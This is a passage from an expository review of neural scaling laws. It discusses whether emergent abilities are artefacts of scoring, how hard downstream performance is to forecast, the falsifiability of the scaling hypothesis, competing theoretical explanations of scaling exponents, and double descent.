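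Some techniques showed the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

A model's score on a task can stay at chance as the model grows, then improve with more scale. On the Word in Context test, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. But greater scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which reads in one direction as GPT-3 does, to score above chance once it had 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 operations of training.

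Wei and colleagues thought the scale at which an ability appears could vary. Better data, for example, might bring an ability out in a smaller model. They also noticed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks with apparent jumps, the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores were still near chance.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this last point into a general explanation. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then p^20.

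| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%, the loss falls by two-thirds, but the share of exact answers stays near zero. That share then rises from about 12% to 82% as accuracy per token goes from 90% to 99%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 70% per token, a model gets fewer than one answer in a thousand exactly right, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

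Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

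The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods: exact match, and multiple-choice grading that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. For the LaMDA models, the jumps in multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. The researchers also deliberately made emergent abilities seem to appear in image models, which had no reputation for them, by scoring the models with a sharp cut-off.

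### What the scoring explanation leaves open

The explanation shows how a steady improvement in a model can produce a sudden change in its score, but the sudden change can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so someone who needs working programs cares about the last column of the table.

It also doesn't follow that anyone could have predicted the jump. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, summarised the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", but a forecaster would need to know the accuracy per token on the particular task very precisely. For an answer of 200 tokens, 99% accuracy per token gives 13% exact answers and 99.5% gives 37%, so an error of half a percentage point can change the forecast almost threefold. These figures assume that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that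 real errors are not. A model's average loss on general text may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on one kind of problem.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20%. It answers correctly if each wrong option gets 10%, but incorrectly if one of them gets 25%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of each option, right or wrong, changes with scale.

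In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found jumps in performance that remained under better scoring. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size. A seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models trained on examples of length up to 35 and were tested on examples of length 40. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing badly. As size increased, the chance of success rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers.

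They saw something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, each time retraining the model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably scored at least 25%.

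Resetting two layers is a substitute for training a large model many times that takes less compute, but the results of full runs may vary less. If they do vary in this way, a smooth average curve would be little help to a developer who can afford only one large run. The developer would need to know the probability that this run succeeds, which can't be estimated from the single model that laboratories usually train at each size.

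### How often task scores follow a regular trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to study the relation between loss and task scores. Scores improved predictably on 18 of them (39%), following a nearly straight line once the loss had been suitably transformed. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

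The trends also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text reversed which collection looked better.

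Results on the same task could differ between laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's experiments, which offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in a similar project. The reverse happened with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend.

The BoolQ case is a reason not to treat 39% as the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. Some of the irregular trends may come from narrow ranges, small models or noisy tests, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods might remove some of them. But a developer choosing a new task cannot tell in advance whether it will show a predictable trend.

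Research suggests that averaging is part of the reason abilities are hard to predict from loss. The usual formulas assume that average loss contains all the information needed to predict performance on every task, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that these formulas are too rigid. For example, a model could lower its average loss by getting better at predicting names and punctuation without improving at arithmetic.

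Loss on a task's own answers can predict abilities better. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a forecast for a group of benchmarks called CORE. The researchers predicted the loss on the answers to each of 17 selected tasks from compute, converted each loss to an accuracy, and used those accuracies to estimate the score on the full group. For a model left out of every fit, they predicted a score of 0.3837 and observed 0.3865. These are very close, although errors on individual tasks may have cancelled out in the overall score.

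Loss predicts abilities less reliably in other settings. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examined models with up to 204 million parameters trained on chemical data. It found that their loss fell as model size and data increased, as expected, but did not always predict how well they performed on chemistry tasks.

It is also unclear how closely models with equal loss match in ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on evidence that they do match, even across different sizes and architectures, as long as they are trained on the same data. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. It also notes that earlier forecasting methods had not been tried on some of the hardest reasoning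 tests, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

Training after pretraining further weakens the link between loss and abilities. As *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, teaching a model to follow instructions can change its scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. A forecast of abilities therefore has to hold both the pretraining and later training methods fixed.

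### Could anything refute the scaling hypothesis?

People often use "the scaling hypothesis" to mean two claims, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Their weak hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law as compute increases. They consider it easy to falsify, because loss might stop falling, but uninteresting unless loss is connected to ability. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that it can't be falsified because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

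They also doubt that existing tests measure abilities in models at all. Different tests of the same human ability tend to give similar results, and evolution and child development help explain what the ability is for. Nobody has a comparable account for language models, so a model's high score on an IQ test, for instance, may not mean what it would for a person.

The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. A power law with a floor also flattens, and since nobody knows where the floor is, a defender can say that a flat curve has reached it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, ignoring the minus sign. All three of Kaplan's exponents are below that range, yet researchers treated his results as leading evidence for scaling laws.

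A defender of a scaling law can also blame a failed fit on poor tuning, and may be right. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations but obtained an accurate one with 256. A specific forecast makes such excuses much harder. Marin forecast a loss of 2.252 for a particular run, so a final loss of 2.4 would have refuted the law behind the forecast, even if some other power law could have fitted the result afterwards.

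They are right that the strong hypothesis can't be refuted when it claims that more scale will eventually bring some new ability, because a defender can always wait for a larger model. OpenAI's 2026 prediction has the same weakness. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company expects further abilities at a lower loss but does not know which. The hypothesis's other claim, that abilities arrive unexpectedly, would be refuted by a method that reliably predicted them, and OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts are a small step towards such a method.

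A developer can also make the strong hypothesis testable by naming an ability, a way of measuring it and a scale before training. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their hypotheses in advance and use several kinds of score, so that a jump in one score is not mistaken for a new ability.

### The "end of scaling" debate

In late 2024, many commentators argued that scaling had stopped working. News reports described disappointment inside OpenAI with a model codenamed Orion, which employees said improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* cited these reports and flattening MMLU scores as signs that AI was levelling off below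 the level of human experts. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called it uneventful.

Refuting a scaling law for loss would have required evidence that a run's loss missed the curve for its training recipe. Employees' impressions and benchmark scores cannot provide that evidence. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on MMLU, so later models had little room to improve on that test. A power law with a floor also implies slowing progress, because each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last.

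The sceptics had a better case against the conclusions companies and investors had drawn from these laws. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* criticised the excitement for resting on the idea that data, parameters and compute predict performance with reasonable precision. If performance means usefulness, the fitted laws had never shown that it was predictable, and a disappointing product is fair evidence against anyone who promised that it was.

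Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 showed that models can become much more capable while their loss barely improves. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. Pachocki acknowledged, according to Mint's *Explained*, that such reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. The loss figures alone cannot show whether the scaling law held over those years, because testing it also requires knowing how much compute each model used, which OpenAI had kept secret for GPT-4.

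Yet the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had crossed an "invisible capability line", where small improvements suddenly put many harder coding problems within reach. A forecast based on pretraining loss would have missed this jump. Part of the explanation may be that long programming tasks need many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task.

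Pretraining then began to improve again, starting with GPT-5.3. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki still described recent progress as "surprisingly slow" and told reporters to expect much larger gains, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Those gains came within months, as loss fell steeply and OpenAI's models began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, so AI had not levelled off below expert level.

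The recovery does not confirm the old scaling laws either, because a law fitted to one training recipe does not predict how much a better one will help. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits the faster fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

### One general ability or many

Forecasting would be easier if most abilities depended on a single underlying one. Benchmark scores give some support to this idea, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. This sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Epoch AI filled gaps in its data with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look somewhat more alike than they are.

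The next most important combination was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at doing tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, which is why the paper's title includes the word "Claudiness".

Epoch AI asks whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent". A deep dimension would be a single ability that governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improved it would improve performance on all of them. The dimension would be contingent if models had many separate abilities and scores rose together only because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on each one.

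A deep ability and a set of contingent ones would produce much the same table of scores, but they support different predictions. If the scores came from a deep ability, they would be a reason to expect progress on tasks that nobody has tested or trained for. If the abilities were contingent, progress on a task would continue only while someone paid for the data and training it needs, and good scores on other tasks would be weak evidence about it.

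Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such training might also improve performance on other tasks. A direct test would measure performance on unusual tasks and check whether the scores follow the general dimension. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

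## Rival explanations of scaling laws

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams measured the exponents of their scaling laws but did not derive them. Other researchers have tried to explain why loss follows a power law and why the exponents have the values they do. Most start from a simplified picture of the data or the network, derive a power law from it, and look for signs that real networks work the same way.

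### The dimension of the data

Recording a photograph with a million pixels takes at least a million numbers, but almost all combinations of a million numbers look like static. Real photographs differ in far fewer ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. A manifold is a smooth set of points within a larger space, and its dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it.

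In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues argued that the dimension d of the data manifold sets the exponent. If a network fits every training example and interpolates between them, its error on a new example depends on the distance to the nearest training example. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions, so the distance falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. If the network is nearly linear between examples and the true function is smooth, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the distance, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as D^(−4/d). The same argument applies to model size, because a network with more parameters can divide the manifold into smaller pieces.

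This argument covers the case in which the growing quantity is the one that holds the model back, which Bahri and colleagues call resolution-limited. In the variance-limited case, the other quantity is the bottleneck. If a small model already has plenty of data, for example, extra data only average out the accidents of which examples it happened to see. That part of the loss falls as 1/D, whatever the data are like. Together these cases give four regimes, in which width means the number of values in each layer of the network:

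| What holds the model back | Exponent for more data | Exponent for a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Too little of the growing quantity | About 4/d | About 4/d |
| Too little of the other quantity | 1 | 1, for width |

In the variance-limited regimes, the measured exponents were close to 1 for several architectures and datasets. Those experiments used either models with about 1,000 parameters and far more examples than parameters, or very wide networks with about 100 examples. Large models used in practice are closer to the resolution-limited regimes.

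To test the 4/d rule, the researchers trained one network to imitate another's labels on artificial inputs, so that they could choose d. The exponents closely matched the prediction. On standard image collections, where they had to estimate d, the relation was less clear. They also found that merging the 100 categories of one image collection into broader ones did not change the exponent, but adding random noise to the images of another did. This fits a theory that the exponent depends on the inputs and not on the labels.

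The rule is harder to test on text. Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 would require a dimension of 42, while the exponent of 0.37 from the refit of Hoffmann's formula would require 11. Unless someone measures the dimension separately, the rule is consistent with either exponent.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) supposed that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used ones first. How often a quantum is used falls as a power of its rank on the list.

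Suppose the share of tokens that need the quantum of rank k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). The average loss on such a token is b if the model lacks the quantum and a if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta then has a loss of

L = a + (b − a)·(share of tokens that need a quantum beyond rank n)

Adding up k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks beyond n gives approximately n^(−α)/α, so the loss above the floor a falls as n^(−α).

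If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its size, and the exponent for model size is α. The exponent for data is smaller, because a model learns a quantum only after its training text has used it a certain number of times, and rare quanta take more text to reach that number. If α = 1, for example, the quantum of rank 2n is four times rarer than the one of rank n. Learning twice as many quanta takes four times as much text and halves the loss above the floor, so the exponent for data is 1/2. In general it is α/(α + 1).

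This account explains how abilities can appear abruptly while the loss curve stays smooth, since the loss averages over thousands of quanta that are each learned suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a power law. But some of the theory's predicted exponents were wrong, even though the data was built to satisfy its assumptions. For loss against the number of training steps, the measured exponent was about 0.45, and the theory predicted 0.29.

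For language, they measured the loss of seven Pythia models, a family with publicly available parameters. The losses of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model's did not. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with a slope of −1.083 on log-log axes. To find quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24.

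They considered this within the margin of error, which they put at 0.2 or more. But the margin is so wide that the test could hardly have failed. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an exponent of 0.24, about three times the measured one, and a margin of 0.2 allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44. The measured exponent is also uncertain. It nearly doubled when Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, added a floor to the fit for the same six models.

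The relation between the exponents for model size and data is a sharper test. Hoffmann's published exponent for model size was 0.34, from which Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts 0.25 for data, and the published value was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues noted that this was slightly closer to their prediction than to equal exponents, though they thought the evidence from all studies was too messy to decide. The later refit of Hoffmann's formula removed this support. It gives 0.35 for model size, from which the theory predicts 0.26 for data, but the refitted value is 0.37. This fits better with equal exponents, which the manifold argument predicts.

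Related models change one assumption at a time. In the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate, which makes the exponents for model size and training steps equal. That seems closer to published results, but neither the domino model nor the quanta model gives realistic exponents when skill frequencies fall in proportion to rank. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) replaces the assumed power law in skill frequencies with the assumption that training has to cross barriers whose heights follow an exponential distribution, and derives a power law for the waiting times. The distribution of barrier heights, like that of skill frequencies, has not been measured.

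Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, which they called quanta. Predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes. They explained this by supposing that predicting most tokens depends on several quanta, but acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

### Many features in few dimensions

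A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. The width is usually at most a few thousand, while vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens. Each list defines an arrow in m-dimensional space. At most m arrows can all be at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than m features has to let some arrows overlap, and each feature then interferes slightly with others. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

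*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) traces the scaling law to this interference. An arrow of length 1 has a component along each of m perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these m components add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Two arrows in random directions therefore have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width m halves this loss. When there are many more arrows than dimensions, arranging them carefully hardly reduces the overlap. For 50,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least 0.00098 in any arrangement, while the average for random directions is 0.001.

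To test this, they trained small networks to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then recover the list. They controlled how many features a network kept by using a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the parameters. When networks kept only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the quanta account. When networks kept all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for three very different frequency patterns. The exponent rose above 1 only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

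Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between token representations fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In Hoffmann's models, the number of parameters grew as m^2.52, so an exponent of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to 0.88 ± 0.06 for width. Both width exponents are below 1 by about twice the stated uncertainty.

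The translation from width to parameters also depends on developers usually making models deeper as they make them wider. If they increased only the width, parameters would grow as about m², and the same 1/m law would give an exponent of 0.5 for parameters. The theory leaves out the layers between a model's input and output. Liu and colleagues suggested that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, but did not derive this. They expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, which developers have enlarged mainly by adding layers. They did not study how loss falls with data.

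### Correlations between distant words

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is about data and makes the most exact predictions of any of these accounts. It starts from the fact that nearby words in a text are more closely related than distant ones. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls approximately as n^(−β).

A model has to learn these correlations from a limited text of P tokens, which adds random noise of about P^(−1/2), just as a poll of more people has a smaller margin of error. A correlation is usable only if it stands out from the noise. The greatest usable distance, n*, is therefore the one at which signal and noise are equal:

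n*^(−β) = P^(−1/2), so n* = P^(1/(2β))

Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context, above the level for unlimited context, falls as n^(−γ). Replacing n with the greatest usable distance gives

loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

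| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

In TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text (2^(2 × 0.88)) and lowers the loss above the floor by about 20%. The exponents measured in training runs agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties, except when the fit for TinyStories included the runs with the most data. In a more detailed test, the researchers plotted separate loss curves for predictions made with different amounts of context and rescaled them using only γ and β. The curves fell approximately onto a single curve, as the theory predicted.

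The formula has no adjustable constants, but the researchers estimated γ from the losses of models trained on the text, because there are far too many possible 20-token contexts to count. Several architectures gave similar curves, including one that relies on counts of token sequences, so γ seems to describe the text rather than a particular network.

A model can make errors because it cannot yet use distant tokens or because it uses near ones badly. The derivation leaves out the second kind of error, on the assumption that it shrinks faster. The researchers found that it did for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but they expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count word sequences.

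The greatest usable distance in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody knows whether the formula holds at that scale. There are already signs of a limit in WikiText, where correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. The researchers used only the first rate, but the theory implies a different exponent once there is enough text to reach past 32 tokens.

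### Random walks without a power law

The quanta and correlation accounts both derive the power law in the loss from power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a network's loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They generated a graph of 8,192 points with about 53,000 randomly placed links, then recorded walks that moved from point to point along randomly chosen links. The points have similar numbers of links, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially, so the data contain no power law. The data also have no obvious manifold, because they are sequences of separate symbols.

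One study trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in a walk on a graph. A power law with a floor fit the loss much better than an exponential curve with a floor. Its average squared error was about 24 times smaller when the amount of data varied and 7 times smaller when model size varied. The paper reports an advantage of 50 to 100 times for data in all its experiments, but its own figures for this graph give about 24.

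An exponential is a fairly easy rival to beat, and other curves, such as the broken power law, might have fit equally well. Part of the result is also unsurprising, because estimating each step's probability by counting would give an excess loss that falls as 1/D from sampling noise alone. But the transformers' exponent for data was 0.75, so their loss fell more slowly than it would with counting.

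Barkeshli and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on text of increasing complexity. The simplest text was generated from a table of how often one token follows another, the next was generated by small transformers trained on web pages, and the most complex was the web pages themselves.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
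| Text from a table of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

So a power law in the data is not necessary for a power law in the loss, but the data still strongly affect the exponents. Theories based on the statistics of text are compatible with this result if they are meant to explain the exponents for language rather than why power laws appear at all.

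The training method may matter as much as the data. Two-layer networks trained on web pages with a more conventional set-up had an exponent for model size of about 0.35, although the batch size and context length also differed. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law for model size might disappear if researchers could find the best training method for each size. When a small model does badly, good parameters often exist but training fails to find them.

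### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines attention heads, the components that let a transformer bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds a previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

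This takes two attention heads in different layers, so a one-layer model cannot do it. The first head marks each token with the one before it, and the second uses those marks to find the token that came after the earlier "cat". Kaplan and colleagues had found that one-layer models departed from the curve that deeper models shared, and induction heads may be part of the reason. If so, they help explain why the law does not extend to one-layer models, but they do not explain its exponent.

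Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, and called this improvement in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, most of the improvement appeared during a brief period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, so other components that form at the same time could be responsible.

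### Whether the accounts compete

| Account | Growing quantity | Predicted exponent | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Data or parameters | About 4/d | Dimension of the inputs |
| Quanta | Parameters | α | How quickly skills become rarer |
| Quanta | Data | α/(α + 1) | How quickly skills become rarer |
| Superposition | Width | About 1 | Geometry of overlapping arrows |
| Distant correlations | Data | γ/(2β) | Two statistics of the text |

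Some of these accounts could be true together, because a model's loss can have several sources. Suppose two mechanisms each contribute one term to the loss above the floor, which is x^(−1) + 0.1·x^(−0.2). At x = 1, the first term is ten times the second, and the curve falls steeply. By x = 1,000, the second is 25 times the first, and the curve is much flatter. Each mechanism would explain the exponent over part of the range, and someone who tested only that part might mistake that mechanism for the whole explanation.

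The superposition and quanta explanations conflict more directly over what a small model lacks. In the quanta account, a small model has not learned the rarer skills, while under strong superposition it represents everything but with more interference than a larger model. The overlaps Liu and colleagues measured favour superposition for tokens, but skills such as addition may still be learned one at a time in the layers their theory leaves out.

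Two mechanisms can also produce the same exponent. Bahri and colleagues derived an exponent of 1 for width from random variation in very wide networks trained on little data. Liu and colleagues derived the same exponent from interference in networks too narrow for their features. An exponent of 1 therefore does not identify the mechanism without further evidence, such as a measurement of how much the features overlap.

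Researchers already knew that these accounts had to produce a power law, so producing one is little reason to prefer any of them. The theory of distant correlations has the best support as an explanation of scaling with data, since it predicted two different exponents from separate measurements. This evidence covers only two collections of text and short contexts.

The number of partly successful explanations should lower confidence in each one, because it shows how easily a wrong or incomplete account can match some of the evidence. It can reasonably raise confidence that loss will follow some power law in a new setting. It gives less reason to trust an extrapolation of one particular exponent, because the explanations imply that the exponent can change at different points and for different reasons.

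### What an explanation adds to a law already in use

An explanation may not improve a forecast of the next run. The predicted exponent for WikiText is uncertain enough that after a 10,000-fold increase in text, the loss above the floor could be from 22% to 34% of its starting value. A direct fit to a few well-tuned runs would probably give a better forecast.

The theory is more useful for finding where the law should fail. If a developer fixes a model's context length, the greatest usable distance will eventually reach that length as the training data grows. More data will then stop helping in the way the theory describes, so the loss should stop following the predicted curve. Someone with only a fitted curve would not know to check the context length.

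An explanation can also change the formula. Hoffmann's law assumes that model size and data do not interact. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta account to derive a different law for training on repeated text. Repeating text does not add new rare skills, so the amount of unique text and the number of parameters jointly limit how many quanta a model can learn. A larger model therefore helps less when unique text is scarce.

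The accounts also suggest different ways to improve the exponent. If the quanta account is right, ordinary text is inefficient because it repeats common skills far more often than a model needs. If a developer could choose text in which every skill appeared just often enough, the number of skills a model learned would grow in proportion to the amount of text. The exponent for data would then rise from α/(α + 1) to α, or from 1/2 to 1 in the earlier example. This may be one reason selected data can beat the usual power law.

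If superposition is the cause, the exponent for width comes from geometry and is hard to change. Liu and colleagues instead recommend training methods that encourage superposition, which could lower a model's loss without making it wider. They cite the nGPT architecture, which keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length and trains faster, as a sign that this may work. A developer who spent money on selecting text because of the quanta account, or on changing the architecture because of superposition, would also be testing that explanation.

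### The prospect of a general theory

Simon and colleagues argue that these partial successes are the beginning of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to start from the rules of training and predict measurable quantities, much as mechanics in physics predicts motion. They consider predicting scaling exponents in advance a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. No framework can yet do this reliably across realistic settings, though they count the work on distant correlations as progress.

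Simon and colleagues' comparison with physical laws that were discovered before they were explained, such as Kepler's and Boyle's, includes only laws that lasted. The Titius–Bode rule for the spacing of planets did not last, and a regularity in a neural network could also fail. They caution that most large-scale measurements of networks do not obey any simple law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

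Some critics point out that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the patterns that need explaining appeared only recently, with large models, and that experiments are now quick to run. Others think language models are too complex to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. For example, they can help researchers choose training settings for a large model from tests on small ones. This is a good answer to the claim that theory is useless, but it doesn't settle whether theories of the parts will ever combine into a theory of a complete language model.

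A further objection is that AI systems will explain neural networks before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly on its own, and expect human experts to remain involved. AI models have recently answered open questions in mathematics, which makes this forecast less certain. Simon and colleagues also argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, which holds whether people or AI systems find it.

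Some critics say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of deep learning. This objection has some force for scaling laws, because most explanations trace the exponent to a property of the data. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both, and the theory of distant correlations supports them. Its γ and β describe the text, but its formula holds only if the network quickly learns to use the available context, which the text doesn't guarantee.

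## Double descent and grokking: two patterns that were later explained

Researchers have only partly explained scaling exponents, but they have got further with two patterns in how models generalise. In double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises near the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then falls again. In grokking, a small network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later in training.

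### The second descent

Statistics textbooks long taught that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls, because the model captures more of the real structure, and then rises, because it also fits the noise. Large neural networks did not seem to follow this rule, since many fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed one curve for both cases. In their clearest experiment, a model computed features, which were fixed, randomly chosen functions of an image, and learned only how much weight to give each one. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added features, the test error fell and then rose in a U shape, peaking at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit every training image and was useless on new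 ones. With more features, the error fell again and ended lower than the bottom of the U. Two-layer neural networks trained on 4,000 digits had a similar peak near 40,000 parameters, ten for each image, because each image has ten outputs to fit.

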